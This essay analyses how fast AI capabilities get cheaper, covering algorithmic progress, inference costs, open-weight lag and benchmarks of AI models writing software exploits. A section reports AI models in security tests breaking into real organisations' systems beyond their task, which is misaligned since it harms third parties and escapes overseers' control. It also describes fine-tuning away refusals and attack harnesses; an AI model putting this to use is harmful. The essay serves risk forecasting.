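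Three estimates cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, give some support to an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the gain is fourfold a year, which means halving every six months. *The Price of Progress* estimated threefold a year, or halving every seven and a half months. But Epoch's figure is for training a model and the threefold estimate is for running one, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if both measured the same thing.

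MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Part of the difference from older estimates is that later developers can use earlier developers' work. Once a large model can solve a problem, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a method called distillation. The older figure of threefold a year covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

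The MIRI estimate is sensitive to the choice of average and of starting models. The rates for individual capability levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a weighted average of about 60 and a median of 16. The developers of two of the starting models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute. Leaving those models out lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44. This sensitivity is useful to forecasters because the more wasteful a first success was, the more later developers can save.

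### Newer capabilities get cheaper faster

Gundlach and colleagues also divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. A capability that costs a thousand times its target price would reach that target in about two years at the faster rate and about thirteen at the slower one.

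Crude demonstrations happen at the edge of what models can do, so the rate for the highest band is probably the right one to use for the first year, while developers still have obvious savings to make. But a score that is in the top band today will be in a lower band in a few years, and the slow fall in the lowest band suggests that the easy savings run out. Applying the 31-fold rate for three years in a row would predict a price about 30,000 times lower, but this assumes that the price keeps falling as fast as it did when the capability was new.

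The high rate may also reflect what developers choose to optimise. They compete on the hardest current tests and have little reason to make old, easy scores even cheaper to reach. The price of a dangerous capability that no company wants to sell could fall more slowly than the price of top scores on a popular benchmark, unless the capability improves as a by-product of something companies do want, such as general programming skill.

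### Why the best models cost more to run

While the price of any given score was falling, the cost of running the top-scoring model was rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on their three tests. Both can happen at once. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next record needs a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last one.

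Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, scores among the best-value models improved by 1.30 logit units a year, which would take a model from 50% to about 79%. With the cost of the run held constant, they improved by 0.68 units, which would take a model from 50% to about 66%. Spending made much less difference on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where progress at the frontier was only 12% to 14% faster than progress at constant cost.

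Rising costs at the frontier also lengthen the time a crude demonstration takes to become cheap. Suppose that the first version of each new capability costs g times as much as the one a year earlier, and that its price then falls by a factor of r each year. The wait for a new capability to reach a fixed target price then grows by ln(g) / ln(r) years every year. If g is 3 and r is 10, the wait is about six months longer for each year's new capabilities than for the previous year's. If g is 18 and r is 5, it is nearly two years longer.

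This calculation is too pessimistic if newer models also do more valuable work. A buyer will pay more for an agent that replaces a week of an engineer's time than for one that replaces a minute. Commercially, it matters whether costs have risen faster than the value of the work, and researchers have disagreed sharply about that.

### Ord's case that the burden will last

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI progress increasingly depends on inference compute, which makes it persistently expensive. A developer pays once to train a model and can spread the cost over millions of users, but someone has to pay for inference every time the model runs. The recent gains came largely from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Ord argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which users have to pay for to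 get the benefit.

He also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In OpenAI's published charts for its model o1, using 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match 100 times more inference compute.

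In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord compared the hourly cost of AI agents with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get the hourly cost.

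At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, but they cost far more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, almost three times as much as the engineer, and failed half of them. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further and further behind the horizons METR reported.

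He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, an expensive predecessor. With corrected prices, those models could be several times cheaper.

### The replies

Denain agreed that a new capability can be expensive at first but argued that it does not stay expensive. Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so the comparison could not show how much cheaper the same performance became afterwards. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

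That fits Denain's overall estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. In his example, recreating the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If prices fall tenfold a year, the task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, it would still cost $2,000 after two years, and at the price index's 3.4-fold rate, about $4,200.

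Denain was also unconvinced by the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and the slopes came from a handful of points. In other, much smaller reinforcement learning experiments, one training method could have more than twice the slope of another.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a different objection. It separates two reasons why a model might use more compute. The model may be doing a larger task, for which a person would also have charged more, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour. A model that completes an eight-hour task for eight times the cost of a one-hour task still costs the same per hour of human work.

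Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with some exceptions such as the systems that won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its essay illustrated the distinction with graphs of invented data, so it did not settle the question.

METR's records of individual runs are better evidence, and they mostly support Redwood. Successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would have charged, and this share did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. When an analyst counts a task as done only if the model did it for less than 1/32 of the human price, the time horizon still doubles about every three months.

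The records also show a flaw in Ord's method. He divided the spending limit needed to reach a time horizon by the length of that horizon. But successes on much longer tasks help raise the estimated horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to cover those tasks too. For GPT-5, this amounts to dividing the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of about an hour and a half. Its successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

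The 3% figure has its own bias, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. It also leaves out failed runs. If these cost as much as successful ones, a 50% success rate doubles the cost per success to about 6% of the human price, not counting the cost of checking which runs failed. For some early reasoning models, including o1 and o3, failed runs were much more expensive than successful ones. Even so, the evidence that typical agent work was becoming uneconomic is weak.

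Ord's concern applies better to demonstrations that use far more compute than normal work would, since these can start well above the human price. Denain's argument is the relevant one for these demonstrations, and it depends on whether his rate of price decline holds for long tasks, where the data are thinnest. Of the three tests that Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to an agent's work, and it is the one for which they could not rule out that prices had stayed the same.

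### What could stop the fall

Denain himself named limits on how far the price can fall. Much of the saving comes from replacing a large model with a smaller one that performs as well, but there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however its developer trains it. If so, the price of the capability can't fall below the price of running a model of that size on the cheapest available hardware.

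Distilled models also seem more brittle, meaning they fail more often when a task differs from what they were trained on. They do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may overstate how far the price of a given capability has fallen. A small model that matches a large one on GPQA Diamond might not match it on a long, unfamiliar job. In that case, the price of doing the job has fallen less than the price of achieving the score.

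Scarce chips are a third possibility. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continued, demand would exceed supply, and providers could charge more for their best models. The estimates are very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models people use are.

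A hardware shortage would probably slow the fall without ending it. The price of a given level of performance on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year, and cheaper hardware contributed a factor of only 1.43. If hardware prices had stayed constant, the price would still have fallen 3.7-fold a year. Rising hardware prices would slow the fall further. Epoch expects a shortage to mainly affect access to the newest models, with ordinary users moving to smaller ones that soon match today's best. Companies would also have a stronger incentive to make their models more efficient.

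### Who gets access, and when

Even when a capability is cheap, the developer of a closed model can still control access to it by refusing requests, watching for misuse and shutting accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model, because users run their own copies and can remove the safeguards. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that releasing the weights of a dangerous model is irreversible.

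Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, using an index that combines many tests. Its May 2026 update found an average of four months since the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives newer and higher figures for particular skills: about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October.

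In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the gap had earlier been six to ten months and that the open models were much cheaper to run.

Open models lag further behind on tests their developers couldn't have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may train more heavily for public tests, or their models may generalize less well to new problems. Either way, the four-month average probably understates the lag for a skill that no popular benchmark measures.

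AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. After a crude demonstration, defenders may have less time than it seems. Suppose a closed model writes an exploit once in a thousand attempts, at a total cost of $50,000. An open-weight model of similar ability might appear about six months later, and a group with the same budget could make the same thousand attempts without being monitored. Only groups with less money would have to wait for the price to fall. People who want to run the model at home would also wait longer, since Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by up to a year.

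### Access and performance

Capabilities can remain unequal as AI gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a trained model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money invested in training compute and f improves as hardware and algorithms get better. The paper distinguishes two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given performance requires less investment, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same investment buys more performance, so those who already spent the most can do things that nobody could do before.

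One example of the access effect is the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. It fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The largest investors, however, have gone beyond 93% and increased their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens their lead.

In Gundlach and colleagues' data for November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had most of the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price people paid per token fell 17% a year, while the price at constant quality fell 71%. Buyers used most of the savings to move to better models.

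Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the hands of the largest investors and then spread. Governments therefore have reason to require those investors to test for such capabilities and share what they find while demonstrations are still costly and access is limited. The investors' lead can also protect others, for example if they use a stronger model to find security flaws before attackers with weaker models do. But the lead gives little protection when performance on a task has a ceiling, because a weaker model can be good enough to cause harm without matching the best one. In fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence, having a better model may not be enough to prevent that harm.

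## Software exploits: from rare success to frequent success

The cost of attacking other people's software has fallen in the same way as the cost of answering puzzles and science questions, although AI developers compete openly to lower only the second. An attack requires finding a vulnerability, or security flaw, and then writing an exploit for it. Language models became good at finding flaws before they became good at writing exploits. In early 2026 the best public model could almost never turn a flaw in a web browser into an exploit, but about two months later a new model did so in most attempts at the same test.

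### The demonstrations of 2024

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave AI agents 15 publicly known software flaws and the official description of each. Within five attempts, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while agents running on GPT-3.5 and several open-weight models exploited none. A single GPT-4 attempt succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52, so each success cost $8.80 on average. The paper estimated the cost of a human expert's time at $25.

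GPT-4 was already cheap and fairly reliable at this task, but it had a lot of help. Without descriptions of the flaws, it exploited only 7% of them, or one in 15. Chris Rohlf, a security engineer, objected that most of the flaws were simple and that the agent could search the web, where working exploits for many of them were easy to find. The researchers withheld their prompts, so outsiders couldn't check how much the agent had worked out for itself.

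Google produced a more convincing result that November. Its agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Because nobody knew about the flaw beforehand, the answer could not have leaked to the agent. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an exploitable memory error in widely used software. But Google's researchers had directed the agent to recent changes in the code, and they thought a conventional testing tool built for SQLite might have done at least as well.

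### Two exploits for $4,000

By early 2026, the best models were routinely finding software flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

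The researchers then asked the model to exploit the flaws it had found. An attempt counted as a success only if the exploit read and wrote a file on the target machine, as a real attacker's exploit would. They ran several hundred attempts from different starting points, at a total cost of about $4,000. Two succeeded, an average of about $2,000 per success.

Even these two exploits would have failed against an ordinary copy of Firefox. The researchers had removed some of the browser's protections, including the sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Ben Asher and colleagues pointed this out themselves but still found the result concerning, and thought it unlikely that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them would "last very long".

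That prediction appeared on 6 March 2026, and on 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that closed much of the gap. Anthropic's security researchers had been testing the model for about a month by then, and all five people who wrote the March report also worked on the April one, so they may already have seen early results when they wrote that the gap would soon close.

### The same test with a new model

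*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more, while Opus 4.6 had produced two. The paper doesn't give Mythos Preview's number of attempts, but it is in the system card, the report on abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic had turned the March experiment into a benchmark with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Each model made five attempts per group, or 250 in all, so Mythos Preview succeeded 72.4% of the time.

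*Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the system card's results, gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 0.8% on the benchmark, which is again two successes, this time in 250 attempts. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had none. The three models worked with the same crashes and missing protections, so the comparison is fair.

However, the attempts were not independent. A model could look through all the crashes and choose which flaw to develop, and nearly every successful attempt used the same two. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, although it made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts. On this version, Opus 4.6 produced no full exploits and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 0.8% of the time. Mythos Preview had therefore become reliable on the two easiest flaws but still succeeded only occasionally on the others.

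Anthropic has continued to use the benchmark with later models:

| Date (2026) | Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.8% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 72.4% |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |

Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5, a general-purpose model, for security work, but it still succeeded more than half the time. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A dangerous capability can therefore become cheap without any AI developer trying to sell it, if it depends on skills that are already commercially valuable.

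Anthropic did not publish the cost of these later runs, but it can be estimated roughly by assuming that the March experiment consisted of 250 attempts at $16 each. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so an attempt with the same number of tokens would cost $80. Dividing by the success rate of 0.724 gives about $110 per success, an 18-fold fall from $2,000 despite the higher price per token. This fall took two months, counting from the release of Opus 4.6, whereas it would have taken 15 months if cost per success fell tenfold a year.

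After that, the success rate could rise by a factor of only 1.4 before reaching 100%, so most further savings had to come from lower prices. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists Mythos 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced prices of $8 and $40. If the newest model succeeds as often as Mythos 5.1 and uses as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.6 did, an exploit on this test now costs about $26. The token assumption is the weakest part of the estimate, because a model that persists longer could easily use several times as many tokens.

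### Missing protections and human help

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the Firefox test targeted only the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages, in a test environment without the sandbox. Another model had supplied the flaws, and Mozilla had already fixed them. All of this is true, and Anthropic disclosed it. The 72% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model could break into an up-to-date browser. But these conditions don't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6, which had the same advantages.

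A harder test, ExploitBench, followed in May. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and left V8's protections switched on. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), each model had six attempts at each flaw, three of them with extra prompts about using its budget. Mythos Preview wrote at least one complete exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model wrote any in the same setup, though one succeeded on two flaws when it ran inside its own proprietary software.

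This answers much, but not all, of the objection about missing protections. A complete exploit on ExploitBench takes over roughly what runs inside one browser tab, and an attacker would still have to get from there to the rest of the computer. By September, Mythos 5.1 was producing complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts (54%). This per-attempt success rate is a stricter measure than the share of flaws that a model exploits at least once in six tries.

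ExploitGym, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, is broader, with 898 flaws in many programs. With protections off and two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. These numbers look low partly because many of the flaws can't be exploited. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the ExploitGym team estimates 60% to 70% can be. On that basis, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

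Human help is harder to measure than missing protections. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote an exploit that gave full control of a server, with no human involvement after the first request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

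People contributed to some of the most serious results. Mythos Preview developed the first stage of several browser exploits by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make them more damaging. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, however, the model had failed to exploit any of the flaws it found that an attacker could reach over a network. Its only successful kernel exploits required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

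Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). A forecaster who had extended that trend would therefore have expected this level of skill by about November 2026. The March demonstration was useful because it showed that the last step, from a flaw to a working exploit, had become possible, but it didn't indicate when success would become frequent.

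Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview had made a similar leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations together reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

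### What counts as the cost of a success

Published costs can be misleading. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues made a thousand such runs for a total of just under $20,000. As they note, the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they could not have known in advance which run would succeed.

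If that flaw was the only valuable result, finding it cost nearly $20,000, about 400 times as much as the successful run. But the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all and they were equally valuable, the average cost was about $500. Anyone comparing this search with a later one would need to know which results each team counted as successes.

The low figure is still useful, because someone who already knew which file to examine would pay something closer to $50. Each of the thousand runs concentrated on a different file, so most of them searched code that did not contain this flaw. The security company AISLE found that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, but this result is weaker than it sounds for the same reason. It is much easier to recognise a flaw once someone has located it than to search an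 entire operating system.

Cost figures for complete exploits are rarer. In April, the researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, about the same as a success in the March Firefox experiment. The exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, but only if a permission that most well-secured computers disable was enabled.

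Anthropic's December 2025 study of smart contracts measured the gain in efficiency more directly. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money automatically, so a flaw in one can let a thief take the money. The researchers tested models in simulation on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Over four successive Claude models released within about six months, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. The same number of tokens produced about 3.4 times as many exploits, equivalent to about an 11-fold increase per year.

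That figure understates the fall in price, because the last of the four models, Opus 4.5, also cost a third as much per token as the first. Together, the two changes cut the cost of a successful exploit to about a tenth in six months. But the median covers only successes, so it leaves out the cost of failures. Better models also exploit harder contracts, so the models' successes may not be on the same tasks.

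The study also included a search that did count failures. The researchers ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, at an average of $1.22 each, or $3,476 in total. It found two new flaws, at a cost of $1,738 each. In simulation, the exploits earned an average of $1,847, a profit of only $109 each. With a margin that small, even a slight fall in token prices would raise profits considerably, and halving the cost would have raised them about ninefold.

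Cheng and colleagues repeated the simulated thefts in May 2026 with 12 newer contracts that none of the models could have seen in training. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, for a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. The simulated takings of successive Claude models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. This measure is a poor guide to cost, however, because a few rich contracts can dominate the total. The trend also has little room to continue on this test, since Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract.

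### Why failed attempts cost so little

Language models are well suited to writing exploits because a program can check whether an exploit works, so failures are easy to discard. In the Firefox test, the check was whether the exploit had copied the secret file. Ben Asher and colleagues call such a check a "task verifier" and found that their models worked best with one. The model can run the check during an attempt, identify what went wrong and try again.

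Memory errors can also be checked well, because existing tools reliably detect when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Opus 4.6's work on Firefox led to 112 bug reports, all describing real bugs. The same tools don't work for logic errors, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password, because the program is doing what its code tells it to. Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect check for such flaws, so people have to do more of the checking.

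People also have to decide how serious a flaw is. Anthropic paid outside experts to review the model's reports before the reports went to developers. In 89% of 198 reviewed cases, the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. That level of agreement reduces the work considerably, but an expert's time still costs far more than an automatic check.

Even an automatic checker may not test for exactly the right thing. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret that proved a break-in 226 times, but in 69 of those cases it used a different flaw from the assigned one. The researchers needed another AI model to judge which flaw it had used. The remaining 157 are the right count for measuring skill at a particular task, but an attacker would care about all 226, because any flaw that gives access is enough.

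Attackers can also install a copy of the target software on their own machines and fail there many times without anyone noticing. Only the finished exploit has to work against a real victim, where a failed attempt might crash the system or alert its owner. As Cheng and colleagues note, attackers may get just one chance, so a reliable exploit is much more useful than one that works occasionally. For one flaw in V8, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits had depended on luck.

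### From one company to many

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could fix flaws before similar models became common. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to be widely available within six to 12 months.

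Other laboratories were already close. Epoch AI placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend in security skills, about level with an early version of Mythos Preview but clearly behind the version Anthropic gave its partners. Some of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models were nearly too easy for both, which hid the difference. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public under the name Fable 5, with safeguards that detect requests for security work and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic rated the unrestricted version only modestly above Mythos Preview on security tasks.

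Such safeguards don't protect against open-weight models, which trail the best closed models in this field by roughly four to seven months. By that estimate, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published its weights on 4 November.

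Moonshot had tried to make the model less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. If the score is treated as the success rate of independent attempts, removing the material raised an attacker's cost per success by only 12%, since 90.5 / 81 is 1.12. Moonshot's measure therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. This is what one would expect if exploitation depends mostly on general programming skill, which no company wants to remove. (The test is a different one from Anthropic's, so the scores don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview.)

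### Models under test enter real systems

Benchmark results don't show whether a model's skills work against real-world systems. Several accidents in 2026 provided some evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions in each test described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet.

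Anthropic found three of the incidents after searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in records that this search had missed. The company then scanned 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Dividing four by either total would not give a meaningful success rate, because most of the models in those records had no internet connection and no reason to attack anyone.

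Tests at AISI give a more useful denominator. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This 21% rate measures how often the model strayed from its task, not how often a deliberate attack would succeed. Models from other companies caused similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

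These incidents are evidence that the skills also work outside tests, at least against some targets. They are weaker evidence about well-defended organisations, because a model that reaches the open internet may just find a poorly protected machine. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that could exploit Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts. Its near-zero success rate on a hard target did not show that it was harmless against easier ones.

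## Getting more from the same model: budgets, tools and fine-tuning

Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, but the testers used one set of instructions, tools and spending limits. Someone who worked harder on the set-up might have got better results from the same model. Every test result reflects the testers' effort as well as the model's ability, so a forecaster needs to know how much effort the testers put in and how much the result would improve with more.

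Elicitation can start with the prompt. A model told to reason step by step writes down intermediate results that it can use later. With tools, it can run a program, read the error message and fix the mistake. Testers connect the tools through a scaffold, software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and summarises old work when the model's memory fills up. A larger token budget gives the model more room to recover from mistakes, and repeated attempts let it start over. Testers can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of the task. This changes the model itself and can remove its tendency to refuse.

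A new scaffold can greatly improve a model's results without any change to the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If each attempt cost the same as before, the scaffold cut the cost per success about fourteenfold, which is more than prices would fall in a year at a rate of tenfold a year.

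Scaffolds still matter for newer models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live corporate network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack. The firm then gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, a scaffold built for hacking, and that model matched Mythos. Such a harness may contain a good deal of its builders' knowledge, in which case the result partly measures human help. But people only have to provide this help once, because anyone can copy the software.

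Testers rarely know who could build the best scaffold, so one solution is to hold a contest. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an AI track at a public hacking competition in March 2025 with 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, and in the top 21% of those that solved anything. But only two AI teams took part, so the contest wasn't a thorough search for the best method.

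### What each method adds

In early 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that every model did better with a larger budget, but most stopped improving far below the maximum. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that this began to change with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

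In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on the same six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five difficult tests outside security. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares ten short runs with one long run at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

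| Test | More tokens than usual | More than one submission | Ten short runs instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

Scores on the two software tests barely rose with more tokens, mainly because testers already allow large budgets for them. The usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro is about 16 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled it. That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where the usual limit is only 16,000 tokens and a budget hundreds of times larger made no difference. A model answering a medical question has no program it can run to find out what to improve.

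Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 points without it. The larger gain is somewhat artificial, because in real life nobody tells a model whether its answers to expert questions are right as it works. Such feedback is more realistic for exploits, because an attacker can check automatically whether they work.

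Newer models generally gained less from starting a problem over. On FrontierMath, the three newest models in the comparison did worse with ten short runs than with a single long run. In 2024, OpenAI previewed what later models could do by sampling o3 1,024 times per puzzle, but a crude demonstration today is more likely to be a single agent that works for a very long time.

A bigger budget can also be wasteful. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose as they raised the budget limit. Runs stop before they can succeed if the limit is too low, but testers keep paying for runs that have already gone wrong if it is too high. The cost per success at one arbitrary limit may therefore overstate what a sensible attacker would pay.

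### A simulated attack in 32 steps

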